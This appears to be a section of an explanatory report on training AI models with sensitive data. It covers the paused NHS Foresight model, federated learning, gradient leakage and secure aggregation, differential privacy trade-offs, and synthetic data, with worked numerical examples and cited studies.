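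medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) proposes that researchers test models inside the environment and take out only what they have learned, such as which patients benefit most from a drug. Staff can check a finding like that, and other scientists can challenge it. The proposal works well when the aim is knowledge, but a hospital that wants a risk estimate for tomorrow's patient needs a model it can run. Sometimes researchers could satisfy both needs by using a large model inside to discover which 20 facts best predict readmission, and then exporting a simple formula based on those facts.

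Before applying for a permit, researchers should settle whether the model's weights are personal data. The access body must delete the health data from the environment within six months after the permit expires. If the weights are personal data, they may have to be deleted too, and the researchers would lose a model that took years to build.

Moving weights between secure environments is different from releasing them. Health-RI, a Dutch health data organisation, quotes a draft TEHDAS2 definition of federated computing in which several environments compute locally and share "only aggregated results or model parameters". TEHDAS2 says the final specification separates the minimum requirements for a single environment from a future network that would make such computing possible. Shared parameters are not necessarily anonymous, so each environment would still have to assess what it sends.

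### NHS England's Foresight model

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a model called Foresight on national health records in a secure data environment run by NHS England, which oversaw the health service in England at the time. Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, such as a diagnosis or a hospital admission.

According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the de-identified data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. Amazon Web Services and Databricks provided the computing power but had no access to the records, the model or its outputs. The team's abstract for the HDR UK conference describes combining eight national datasets into a timeline of codes for each patient and training a model with 243 million weights from scratch. The team planned to test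 how well Foresight predicted hospital admission and death from COVID-19 within 30 days, and other medical events in 2023, after its training period ended.

The research team's slides, *UK AI 2025 (2025)*, state that both the model and its predictions had to remain in the environment. This avoided the question of exporting weights, but the purpose of the training caused problems.

Some of the data came from general practitioners' (GPs') records, which NHS England had collected under a legal direction. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* confirms that the direction covered only COVID-19 purposes. In June 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had told it the data was being used to train an AI model. Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reports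 that the committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, wanted to be sure that nobody was using patients' data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. NHS England defended the safeguards, saying that a data sharing agreement covered the work, a GP advisory group had reviewed it, and results could leave the controlled environment only after NHS staff had checked them.

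These safeguards address concerns about leaks better than concerns about the purpose of the training. The researchers could reasonably describe predicting COVID-19 admissions, and perhaps studying the pandemic's indirect effects, as COVID-19 research. But a model that learns to predict more than 40,000 types of event has many other uses, and the case study lists expanding beyond COVID-19 research as an aim. That expansion would have needed new permission. The doctors' groups had good reason to ask whether training a general model already went beyond the original permission.

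Patients had limited control over whether their data was included. ZME Science reports that the project excluded people who had declined to share their GP records, but that this opt-out did not cover sources such as hospital visits and vaccinations. Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, acknowledged that such rich data made it very hard to be completely certain that nobody could identify an individual.

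medConfidential reported in the second half of 2026 that Foresight was still on hold. It quotes an August 2026 preprint in which the researchers say that, before the pause, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset, and had run initial evaluations. They had not yet asked to export the results, so there are no public figures on Foresight's accuracy.

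medConfidential also gives an account of the Information Commissioner's inquiry. It says the regulator accepted that NHS England, and not HDR UK, was the controller of the data, and that the original complaint therefore fell away. The investigation report does not seem to be public, so this account rests on a campaign group that opposed the project. medConfidential adds that the team has not submitted Foresight for approval since the pause.

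The government has since widened the permitted uses of the GP data, but the change doesn't obviously help Foresight. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) describes directions issued in February that let NHS England share the data for purposes beyond COVID-19. The directions cover approved studies whose participants have consented or, if they lack the capacity to decide, have a consultee who advised that they take part. Nobody asked Foresight's 57 million patients for consent. To resume, the project would have to show that training the model falls within the original COVID-19 purpose, or obtain a new legal basis for using the GP records.

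## Can several institutions train one model without pooling their records?

Several hospitals or banks can train one model while each keeps its records on its own machines. In federated learning, the sites exchange model updates instead of records, and a server usually combines the updates. In hospital trials, the shared model has generally predicted better than models trained at single sites, especially for small hospitals. However, the updates can reveal information about patients, and each site still needs permission to train on its records.

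Federated learning is most useful when no single institution has enough cases. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, a paper on anal cancer, notes that patients with rare cancers are spread across many hospitals and regions, so it is hard to assemble a large, detailed dataset in one place.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term "federated learning" for a way to train Google's models on people's phones. Their algorithm, federated averaging, works the same way for hospitals:

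1. The server sends the same model to every site.
2. Each site trains the model on its own records.
3. Each site returns its new weights, or the change from the old ones.
4. The server averages the results, counting each site in proportion to its number of records.
5. The server sends out the averaged model, and the next round begins.

For K sites, the server computes each weight as

new weight = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

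Here n₁ is the number of records at the first site, n is the total across all sites, and w₁ is the weight after training at the first site.

Suppose one hospital has 900 patients, another has 100, and a weight starts the round at 0.500. Training moves it to 0.520 at the large hospital and 0.420 at the small one. The server computes

0.9 × 0.520 + 0.1 × 0.420 = 0.510

The weight has risen, although the small hospital's patients pointed the other way.

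If each site computed one gradient per round on all its records, the weighted average would equal the gradient on the pooled records, so federated training would give the same result as pooling. But the sites would have to communicate after every step. McMahan and colleagues let each site take many steps between rounds, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their tests, but the result is no longer identical to that of pooled training.

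Averaging also depends on the models starting from the same weights. The same team trained two small models to read handwritten digits, each on a different set of 600 examples. The averaged model was much better than either one when both started from the same random weights, but bad when they started from different weights. This is because the same weight can play different roles in two separately trained models.

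### When the sites differ

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and coding, so local training adjusts the shared model differently at each one. Suppose the large hospital records blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre and the small one in millimoles per litre, a unit about 18 times larger. If the right weight for glucose is 0.01 at the large hospital, it is 0.18 at the small one. The server's weighted average is 0.027, which is nearly three times the right weight for the large hospital and far too low for the small one.

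Engineers can prevent this error by converting the units before training, but they can't remove the differences between the sites' patients. If one hospital mostly treats severe cases and the other mild ones, local training will fit each hospital's copy of the model to its own patients. Averaging the copies more often limits this drift but requires more communication. A site can also fine-tune the finished model on its own records, though a very small site has little data for this.

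Differences in equipment also matter after training. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, which describes a competition on outlining brain tumours, notes that models perform poorly at new hospitals whose scanners and patients differ from those in the training data. Consortia should therefore report accuracy for each site, because an average dominated by large hospitals can hide poor accuracy at a small one.

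Bad data are harder to spot when nobody can see all the records. *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (AEPD and EDPS, 2025), a joint report by the Spanish and EU data protection authorities, suggests comparing statistics about each site's data and testing whether a site's update improves the shared model. The server can also look for unusual updates, which may come from a faulty export or someone deliberately corrupting the model. But an update may also be unusual because a hospital treats unusual patients, and rejecting it could remove cases that the other sites lack.

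### What hospitals have gained

*Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) describes an early large trial of federated learning during the COVID-19 pandemic. Twenty institutions on five continents trained a model called EXAM on 16,148 cases. The model used a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen support a patient would need within 24 or 72 hours.

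For the 24-hour prediction, EXAM's average AUROC was above 0.92. This was 16% higher than the average for models trained and tested on a single site's patients, which implies a local average of about 0.79. When the team tested each local model on patients from all the sites, EXAM's advantage grew to 38%. Sites with few patients or mostly mild cases benefited substantially.

The reported baseline was models that each hospital trained on its own records, not a model trained on pooled records. The comparison therefore shows the value of learning from more hospitals, but not how much accuracy the sites lost by keeping their records apart. Many of the researchers worked for NVIDIA, whose software the project used.

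In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) used scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites to train a model that outlines glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The aim was to improve existing models without sharing patient data, according to *OpenFL*, which describes the project's software. The final model outlined the part of the tumour that surgeons target 33% better than a model trained on public data, and the whole tumour 23% better. Here too, the comparison model had learned from fewer patients.

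*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) measured how the benefit depends on a hospital's size and the type of model, using records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. The table shows the average gain in AUROC over local training.

| Type of model | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts | 0.0018 |
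| Small neural network | 0.0599 |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 0.0528 |

The substantial gains were mostly in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. A small hospital has little influence on the average, but it often gains most because its own model is poor. The almost negligible gain for logistic regression suggests that a hospital should try a simple local model before joining a consortium.

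### Fine-tuning language models together

Sending all the weights of a large language model every round would be slow. With LoRA, the sites need to exchange only their adapters. In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights, each site would send about 0.4 gigabytes per round instead of 140.

Averaging LoRA adapters can introduce an error because LoRA's change to the model is the product of two matrices, B and A, and the product of two averages is generally not the average of the products. Suppose B and A are single numbers, 4 and 1 at one site and 2 and 3 at another of equal size. The sites' changes are 4 and 6, which average 5. If the server averages B and A separately, it gets 3 × 2 = 6. One solution is to keep A fixed and identical at every site, and to train and average only B.

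*Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested federated LoRA on extracting information from clinical notes. The federated model scored 0.793 on one dataset at linking related facts in a note, such as a drug and its dose. That was about 70% higher than the score of a fine-tuned BERT model, an older and much smaller type of language model. Some of that gain probably comes from the stronger base model rather than from federation. According to the paper, BERT models need much less computing power, which matters to a hospital with one graphics processor.

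### Trials by banks

Banks have a similar reason to cooperate, because criminals move money between them. Swift, the cooperative that runs a payment messaging network for banks, tested a federated model with 13 financial institutions. Swift (2025) reports that the model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data.

The test used ten million artificial transactions, so it does not show how much real fraud the model would catch. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions. According to PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training*, the design keeps each bank's data encrypted and combines the banks' results through secure aggregation, explained below. BNY's *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Financial Transactions through Decentralized AI* describes another proof of concept, Project AIKYA, which BNY ran with J.P. Morgan's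 Kinexys unit.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, compared federated learning with pooling in *Project Aurora* (2023), using synthetic payments with money laundering schemes planted in them. The project tested four ways for banks to cooperate and compared them with fixed rules that each bank applied to its own payments.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
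|---|---|---|
| Pooling within each country | About 60% | Nearly 80% |
| Pooling across countries | About 75% | 80% |
| Pooling within countries, federated learning between them | 70% | Over 75% |
| Federated learning among all banks | Slightly below 70% | 40% |

The pooled payments were encrypted or had noise added. The fully federated model found nearly as many launderers as the international pool, but it raised many more false alarms and missed links between banks. Missing such links is a basic limit of federated learning, because each bank can use the shared model only on its own payments. If money passes through accounts at three banks, none of them sees the whole chain.

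The comparison with fixed rules also doesn't separate the effect of cooperation from that of machine learning. According to BIS's summary, international pooling found three times as many launderers as the rules did, and the hybrid arrangement found almost twice as many, which is hard to reconcile with shares of 75% and 70%. In July 2025, BIS's *Project Aurora* web page still described real-world trials as a plan.

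PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026) reports that five Singapore banks have begun pooling transaction data to find scam patterns that a single bank could miss. Aurora's results suggest that pooling is better for tracing networks, but it creates a shared collection of customers' payment data that the banks have to protect.

### How an update can reveal a record

In a simple model, an update computed from one patient can reveal that patient's record exactly. Take a logistic regression that predicts readmission from age and blood pressure. The gradient for each weight is the prediction error multiplied by the patient's value, and the gradient for the model's constant term is the error alone. Suppose the patient is 58, has a blood pressure of 140 and was readmitted, and the model had predicted a 50% risk. The error is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the hospital sends:

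- age: −0.5 × 58 = −29
- blood pressure: −0.5 × 140 = −70
- constant: −0.5

The server divides the first two numbers by the third and gets 58 and 140. If the hospital had averaged the gradients of 100 patients, the same division would give only a mixture of their values, which many different groups of patients could have produced.

For larger models, an attacker can guess a record, compute the gradient it would produce, and adjust the guess until the gradient matches the real one. In 2019, researchers at MIT used this method to recover small images and short texts from gradients computed on at most a few examples at a time. Reconstruction is easiest when

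- the update comes from very few records,
- the site took only one training step, and
- the attacker knows the model's weights and can see that site's update separately.

The server in ordinary federated averaging meets the last condition. Text can be especially exposed. McMahan and colleagues point out that if a model takes word counts as input, the nonzero gradients can reveal exactly which words a user typed. If a model has separate weights for each diagnosis code, its gradients could reveal a rare diagnosis in the same way.

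Most updates in hospital projects cover many patients and many training steps, which makes reconstruction much harder. The AEPD and EDPS report concludes that reconstruction works for only a fraction of the training data and may be impossible in most cases. An attacker may still be able to infer that a particular person's records were used in training. *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, advises organisations to consider whether an attacker could see a single site's update, watch the model change over time, or manipulate the model. If they find that updates may expose identifiable information, they should add other protections.

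Flores and colleagues encrypted EXAM's updates on the way to the server, which prevents eavesdroppers from reading them but not the server's operator. They also found that the model did about as well when sites sent only the largest 25% of their weight changes. That reduces what an attacker receives, but the largest changes may also be the most revealing. Adding random noise to the updates can give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but it makes the model somewhat less accurate.

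### Letting the server see only the sum

The server needs only the total of the updates to compute an average. Secure aggregation gives it that total while hiding each site's contribution. Each site multiplies its update by its number of records, then adds random numbers, called masks, that cancel out across the sites.

Suppose the results for one weight are 5 at site A, 3 at site B and 4 at site C. Each pair of sites secretly agrees on a mask: 20 for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 11 for B and C. One site in each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

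| Site | True value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +20 +7 | 32 |
| B | 3 | −20 +11 | −6 |
| C | 4 | −7 −11 | −14 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server can compute the total, 12, but not A's value, 5. Real systems draw masks from such a large range that a masked value alone reveals nothing about the original.

If site C's connection fails after the sites have agreed on their masks, the server receives only 32 and −6. These add up to 26, but the true total for A and B is 8. Practical systems therefore let the remaining sites help the server remove the missing site's masks.

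Secure aggregation protects less when there are few sites. With two sites, either one can subtract its own update from the total and learn the other's. With three, two sites that share their updates can work out the third's. The total may also reveal information about a patient if the sites trained on very few records, and the finished model can still contain memorised records from any site.

Hiding individual updates also makes it harder to detect a faulty or malicious site, because the server can no longer inspect each update. A consortium of ten hospitals that know and audit each other may accept this risk more easily than a project open to anyone.

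### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Hospitals could encrypt their updates, have the server add them, and decrypt only the total. They would have to keep the decryption key from the server, and ideally they would split it among themselves so that no single hospital could decrypt another's update.

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. For example, a hospital can split the number 5 into random shares of 12 and −7 and send each to a different server. Neither share alone reveals the number. If every hospital does the same, each server can add up the shares it received, and the servers can then combine only their totals to get the sum for all the hospitals. The protection fails if the servers show each other the individual shares.

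These techniques can also help when institutions hold different facts about the same people, as a bank and an insurer might about customers they share. The AEPD and EDPS report describes private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries their datasets share without exchanging the datasets.

Adding encrypted updates takes a manageable amount of computation, though the encrypted updates can be much larger than the originals. Training a whole model under encryption can be thousands of times slower than ordinary training, so it is realistic only for small models. Running the aggregation server on protected hardware is usually faster, but the hospitals must then trust the chip. BIS warns that encrypted personal data may still count as pseudonymised, because someone with the key can recover them.

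### "The data never leave"

In federated learning, training on a hospital's own server is still processing under the GDPR, even though no records leave the site. Supporters are therefore wrong when they present it, as they sometimes do, as a way around data protection law. Each hospital needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception, and Hogan Lovells' *AI and federated learning* confirms that the law must permit the local training. If one of ten participating hospitals has no valid exception, its training is unlawful however well the server protects its updates.

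Federated learning makes some legal duties easier to meet. It supports data minimisation, avoids a central database that hackers could steal, and can strengthen a hospital's impact assessment. For a bank relying on legitimate interests, keeping customers' payment records in-house would help in the balancing test.

Updates may be personal data. The AEPD and EDPS report says that the controller has to assess case by case whether they are anonymous, not assume it. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, if the server's operator works on a hospital's behalf, the test is whether the hospital could identify the patients. The hospital should therefore treat its individual updates as personal data unless testing shows otherwise. Sending them to a server in the United States would then be a transfer. An aggregate of updates from many sites is easier to defend as anonymous.

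A model update that could identify a patient is PHI, so hospitals with different patients generally can't exchange such updates under HIPAA's permission for health care operations. They could instead have a shared vendor combine the updates under HIPAA's data aggregation provision, as long as the model serves the hospitals' own operations.

Under the GDPR, hospitals that together decide why and how to train a model are probably joint controllers. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2018, in a case about a Facebook fan page, that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the personal data. A hospital can therefore share responsibility for the training even if it never sees another hospital's records. Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree who informs patients and who answers their requests, but patients may exercise their rights against any of them. A cloud company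 that only runs the server on the hospitals' instructions is a processor.

When a patient withdraws consent, only her own hospital has to remove her records from later training. Hogan Lovells lists easier consent management as an advantage because withdrawal affects only the local site, but every site that holds a copy of the shared model may be affected if the patient also has a right to erasure and the model contains her data. To retrain without her data, all the hospitals would have to repeat every round from the one that first used her record, because each later update built on a model her data had influenced. The hospitals should agree before the first round who stores the checkpoints, who pays for retraining, and whether a hospital that leaves may keep the model.

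## What do differential privacy and synthetic data protect, and what do they cost?

Secure environments and federated learning limit who can see the records, but the finished model may still have memorised some of them. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones, which others can train on instead. Both usually make models less accurate, especially for rare diseases and small groups, and neither automatically makes data legally anonymous.

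### The definition

Suppose a hospital could train the same model twice, once with a patient's record and once without it. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could produce many different models. Under differential privacy, any given result must be almost as likely without her record as with it. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure A is differentially private if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

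Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε), also called the privacy budget, limits how much one record can raise the probability of any result, to a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. At ε = 0.1, one record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely (e^0.1 ≈ 1.105).

Delta (δ) is an extra probability that allows for cases in which the epsilon limit fails. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen person's whole record would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset. For the illustrative EU bank, which has 5 million customers, δ should be well below 0.0000002.

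The simplest use of differential privacy is publishing a count. One patient can change the number of HIV patients at a hospital by at most 1, so the hospital can protect her by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the published number is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters for a count of 4,000 but makes a count of 6 useless.

Differential privacy limits only what someone could learn about a person because her own record was included in the data. It does not hide general patterns. If a model learns that smokers often develop lung cancer, an insurer can apply this to a smoker whose record was never in the data.

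### What epsilon means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain patient was in the training data. With δ at zero, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts with even odds can therefore reach a certainty of at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The table also shows an attacker who starts by thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance.

| ε | Starting from 50% | Starting from 0.1% |
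|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.73% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 74.9% |

At ε = 1, the attacker remains in real doubt. At ε = 8, the mathematics alone rules out very little.

The budget also adds up over repeated releases. ICO's *Privacy enhancing technologies* (2023), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of an annual dataset queried ten times at ε = 0.1 each, for a total of 1 a year, or 5 after five years. If the bank retrained its fraud model every month at ε = 1, the total for customers whose data were in every version would reach 12 within a year by simple addition. More precise accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with every version.

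### Private training, step by step

The usual way to train a model with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes ordinary training as follows:

1. The software draws a random batch of examples.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a chosen limit, C, to that length.
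4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total, and divides by the size of the batch.
5. It uses the noisy average to adjust the weights.
6. A program called a privacy accountant tracks how much of the budget the run has spent, and training stops at the limit.

Suppose a model has two weights and one patient's gradient is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the clipping limit C is 1, the software divides both numbers by 5 and gets (0.6, 0.8). However unusual her record is, it can change the total gradient by a length of at most 1, and the noise hides a change of that size.

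Large batches reduce the effect of the noise. If the noise in the total has a typical size of 1, its size in the average is 0.01 for a batch of 100 examples and 0.0001 for a batch of 10,000. Google used about 518,000 examples per batch, on 2,048 chips, to train the language model VaultGemma, but a hospital with 12,000 X-rays can't use batches that large.

Once training ends, people can query the model as often as they like without using more of the privacy budget, because its answers depend on the training data only through the weights, which already have the differential privacy guarantee. This property is called post-processing.

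*Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025) also describes a method that adds noise to models' votes instead of to gradients. A hospital divides its patients into groups and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on how to label public examples, software adds noise to the vote counts, and a "student" model learns from the winning labels. Each patient's data can change only one teacher's vote. The method needs public examples that resemble the private ones, and these are scarce for clinical notes.

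### Protecting a note or protecting a patient

An epsilon is meaningful only if the organisation also states what counts as one record. Suppose the illustrative hospital group trains with ε = 1 for each note. By the simple rule that Chua and colleagues give, a patient with 40 notes has a guarantee of only

40 × 1 = 40

Since e^40 is about 235 quadrillion, this allows an attacker to be almost completely certain. Delta also grows, from 0.00001 per note to more than 1 for the patient, which provides no protection because a probability can't exceed 1. Tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD, but the patient still has much weaker protection than each note. Patients with the most notes are often the sickest, so protection may be weakest for those with the most sensitive records.

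The group could instead cap the number of notes per patient and add enough noise to cover all of a patient's notes. Or it could draw a random batch of patients, average the gradients of each patient's notes, and clip each patient's average.

Chua and colleagues tested both approaches by fine-tuning a small language model on emails from the energy company Enron. Half the senders wrote about two emails or fewer, but one wrote 5,049. The team measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. With up to ten emails per sender, perplexity was 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. On a set of book summaries, it rose only from 25.6 to 27.3 at ε = 1. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) warns that protecting each user's entire data can greatly reduce performance when there are few users.

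Many published results use a weaker unit of privacy. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. The bank should protect each customer's full payment history, because one customer may make hundreds of payments a year.

Even protection for whole patients can miss information about them in other people's records. If a woman's diagnosis also appears in her brother's notes, leaving out her own notes doesn't remove it.

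### What privacy costs in accuracy

*VaultGemma* (2025), by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, describes a language model with 1 billion weights that Google trained entirely with differential privacy, at ε ≤ 2. It answered 11.2% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size. On easy science questions it scored 51.8%, compared with 71.3%. The developers say it is roughly as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

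*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found that VaultGemma made more factual errors than Gemma 3, with an average factual score of 43.2% on AI topics compared with 51.9%. Some of these gaps probably come from Gemma 3's newer training methods, since VaultGemma used the data and recipe of the older Gemma 2.

A hospital can usually avoid most of these drawbacks by starting from an ordinary public model and applying differential privacy only when fine-tuning on its notes. This protects its patients, but not the people mentioned in the public text used to train the original model.

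The choice of starting model matters a great deal. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, using 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They trained models to recognise conditions such as pneumonia, with a privacy guarantee for each X-ray. The table shows the average AUROC.

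| Starting model | Without privacy | At ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.639 | 0.521 |
| Trained on labelled everyday images | 0.846 | 0.668 |
| Trained on unlabelled web images | 0.857 | 0.732 |
| Trained on other chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| The same, with differential privacy | 0.844 | 0.772 |

A model already trained on X-rays needs smaller changes, so the noise added for differential privacy does less damage. But the best starting model had been trained on data from another hospital's patients without differential privacy. Protecting those patients too, at ε of about 8, reduced performance by another 0.049.

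Relaxing the privacy budget to ε ≤ 9 raised the best model's average score surprisingly little, to about 0.83. Training a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights helped more, cutting the loss at ε ≤ 1 by about half on the two datasets where the team tried it. A poor starting model did the most harm on the smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images. There, the score of the model first trained on everyday images fell from 0.885 to 0.594.

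Clinical text has proved harder. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models with 1 billion weights to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, using 44,778 notes from MIMIC. Without differential privacy, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.521. DP-SGD reduced it to 0.258 at ε = 2 and 0.304 at ε = 6. Both are drops of more than 40%, and a hospital would be unlikely to use a coding tool that lost so much accuracy.

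The best private method tested reached 0.330 at ε = 6. It used DP-SGD to train two larger models, one that writes artificial notes and one that estimates the probability of each code, and then trained a small model on their outputs. This took 38 to 49 hours, compared with 5 to 10 for ordinary DP-SGD and 3 for training without differential privacy.

The closest comparison for the bank's card transactions is medical data in tables. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 medical studies. In one, by Al Aziz and colleagues, the AUROC on tabular data fell from 0.98 to 0.70 at ε = 1, but only to 0.92 at ε = 10. The bank's 5 million customers allow large batches, which should help accuracy. But fraud is an anomaly, and the ICO considers differential privacy better suited to broad trends than to detecting anomalies.

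### Rare diseases and small groups

Differential privacy prevents a model from depending heavily on any one person, which also makes it hard to learn patterns that appear in only a few people. Suppose 30 of the bank's 5 million customers were victims of a new type of fraud. Only about one in 17 random batches of 10,000 customers would include a victim. Clipping limits that customer's contribution, while the software adds noise to every weight in every batch.

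Dufour and Duncan found that their private models generally did worse on rarer diagnosis codes. All the codes they tested were among the 50 most common in the data, so the experiment didn't cover truly rare diseases, for which the loss in performance would probably be greater.

In the X-ray study, the models usually scored lowest on patients aged 70 or over. Differential privacy at ε ≤ 1 lowered the worst group's AUROC by 0.059 for the best starting model, slightly more than the average loss of 0.051. The model that started from unlabelled web images lost 0.156 for the worst group and 0.125 on average. The gap between groups can be misleading on its own, because the model that started from random weights had the smallest age gap only by being close to guessing for everyone. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst group's score as well as the gap.

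Small groups may also remain at greater privacy risk. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) points out that membership inference may succeed more often against some groups, even if the model has passed separate checks for fairness and privacy. A hospital should therefore measure accuracy and attack success for each group. Mohammadi and colleagues found that most medical studies of differential privacy did not report results by group.

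### Guarantees and measured attacks

Attacks on differentially private models usually succeed much less often than epsilon allows. Dufour and Duncan tested membership inference with equal numbers of notes from inside and outside the training data, so the attacker started with even odds. An ε of 6 would allow the attacker to be 99.75% certain that a note was in the training data. But the attack's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.51 for every private model, which is no better than guessing.

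The bound is higher because it has to cover the worst case, in which an attacker knows every other record, sees every step of training and targets the most exposed person. The attacker in the experiment saw only the finished model's predictions.

Attack success did not rise between ε = 2 and ε = 6, and Dufour and Duncan suggest that, within this range, having noise matters more than the exact epsilon. This is weak support for choosing a large epsilon. The same attack barely worked even on the model without differential privacy, scoring only 0.565, so its results show little about how well the protection works. In the tests on family doctors' notes described earlier, an unprotected model copied real passages once the attacker knew a patient's appointment details. A hospital should test its private model with attacks at least that strong.

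Google tested its differentially private model, VaultGemma, by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it continued them correctly, allowing small differences. Google detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every non-private Gemma model it tested.

Differential privacy with a small epsilon protects even against attacks nobody has invented yet, but only if the software satisfies the assumptions of the mathematical proof. For example, trying many settings on the private records and keeping the best model adds to the privacy loss, and the software that tracks that loss leaves this out unless engineers include it.

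### How synthetic records are made

An organisation makes synthetic data by training a generator on real records and using it to produce artificial ones. A simple generator for tables might pick an age and sex based on how common they are in a hospital's records, then a diagnosis based on how common it is for that age and sex, and then a drug often given for that diagnosis.

More complex generators are neural networks. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces synthetic records while a second classifies records as real or synthetic, and training improves both. For clinical notes, Dufour and Duncan fine-tuned a language model on real discharge summaries labelled with their diagnosis codes, then used it to generate new summaries from codes.

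A dataset may be fully or partially synthetic. The ICO gives the example of emergency department records in which the location and time are synthetic but the cause of admission is real. The real values in such a record still describe an actual patient.

A hospital can use synthetic records to test software, share examples with a vendor or train another model. It still needs legal permission to train the generator, because the training uses real patients' records.

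### Testing usefulness and leakage

The most direct test of usefulness is to train a model on synthetic records and test it on real ones. When Dufour and Duncan did this with as many synthetic notes as real ones, the coding model's F1 was about 0.22. They tested only a differentially private generator, so we can't tell how much the privacy noise lowered the score. But the score hardly changed when they relaxed ε from 2 to 6, and a model trained directly on real notes at ε = 6 scored 0.304, so poor synthetic text was probably a large part of the problem.

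Synthetic data can also pass simple checks and still be misleading. A generator may reproduce the right numbers of diabetics and kidney patients but miss how often the two conditions occur together. The synthetic data also carries over the biases in the original records.

Synthetic data are not anonymous by default, because a generator can memorise its training data like any other model. For example, the model that leaked the family doctors' notes copied from real notes while writing new ones. The ICO lists membership inference among the attacks that have worked against some kinds of synthetic data.

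A common check compares each synthetic record's distance to the nearest real record in the training data with its distance to the nearest real record that the generator never saw. If synthetic records are consistently closer to the training data, the generator is probably copying. This check can miss subtler leaks, such as a combination of facts that lets someone infer a patient's diagnosis.

Outliers are the hardest records to protect. If a hospital has one 97-year-old patient with a rare blood disease, a realistic generator may produce a nearly identical patient. Removing her record before training prevents this but makes the synthetic data less complete. Fraud detection often depends on outliers, and the ICO acknowledges that there may be no acceptable balance between usefulness and protection.

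### When the generator is differentially private

If an organisation trains the generator with DP-SGD, the privacy guarantee also covers the synthetic records, because generating them is post-processing. The organisation can then produce any number of records, and train any number of models on them, without using more of the privacy budget. This is a major advantage over running DP-SGD on the real data for each new model, which uses more of the budget each time.

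The guarantee has the same limits as for any other model. If ε = 1 applies to each note, a patient with 40 notes is poorly protected. The guarantee doesn't cover real values left in partially synthetic records. If staff later compare the synthetic records with the real ones and keep only the best matches, that selection uses the real data, so it needs its own share of the privacy budget.

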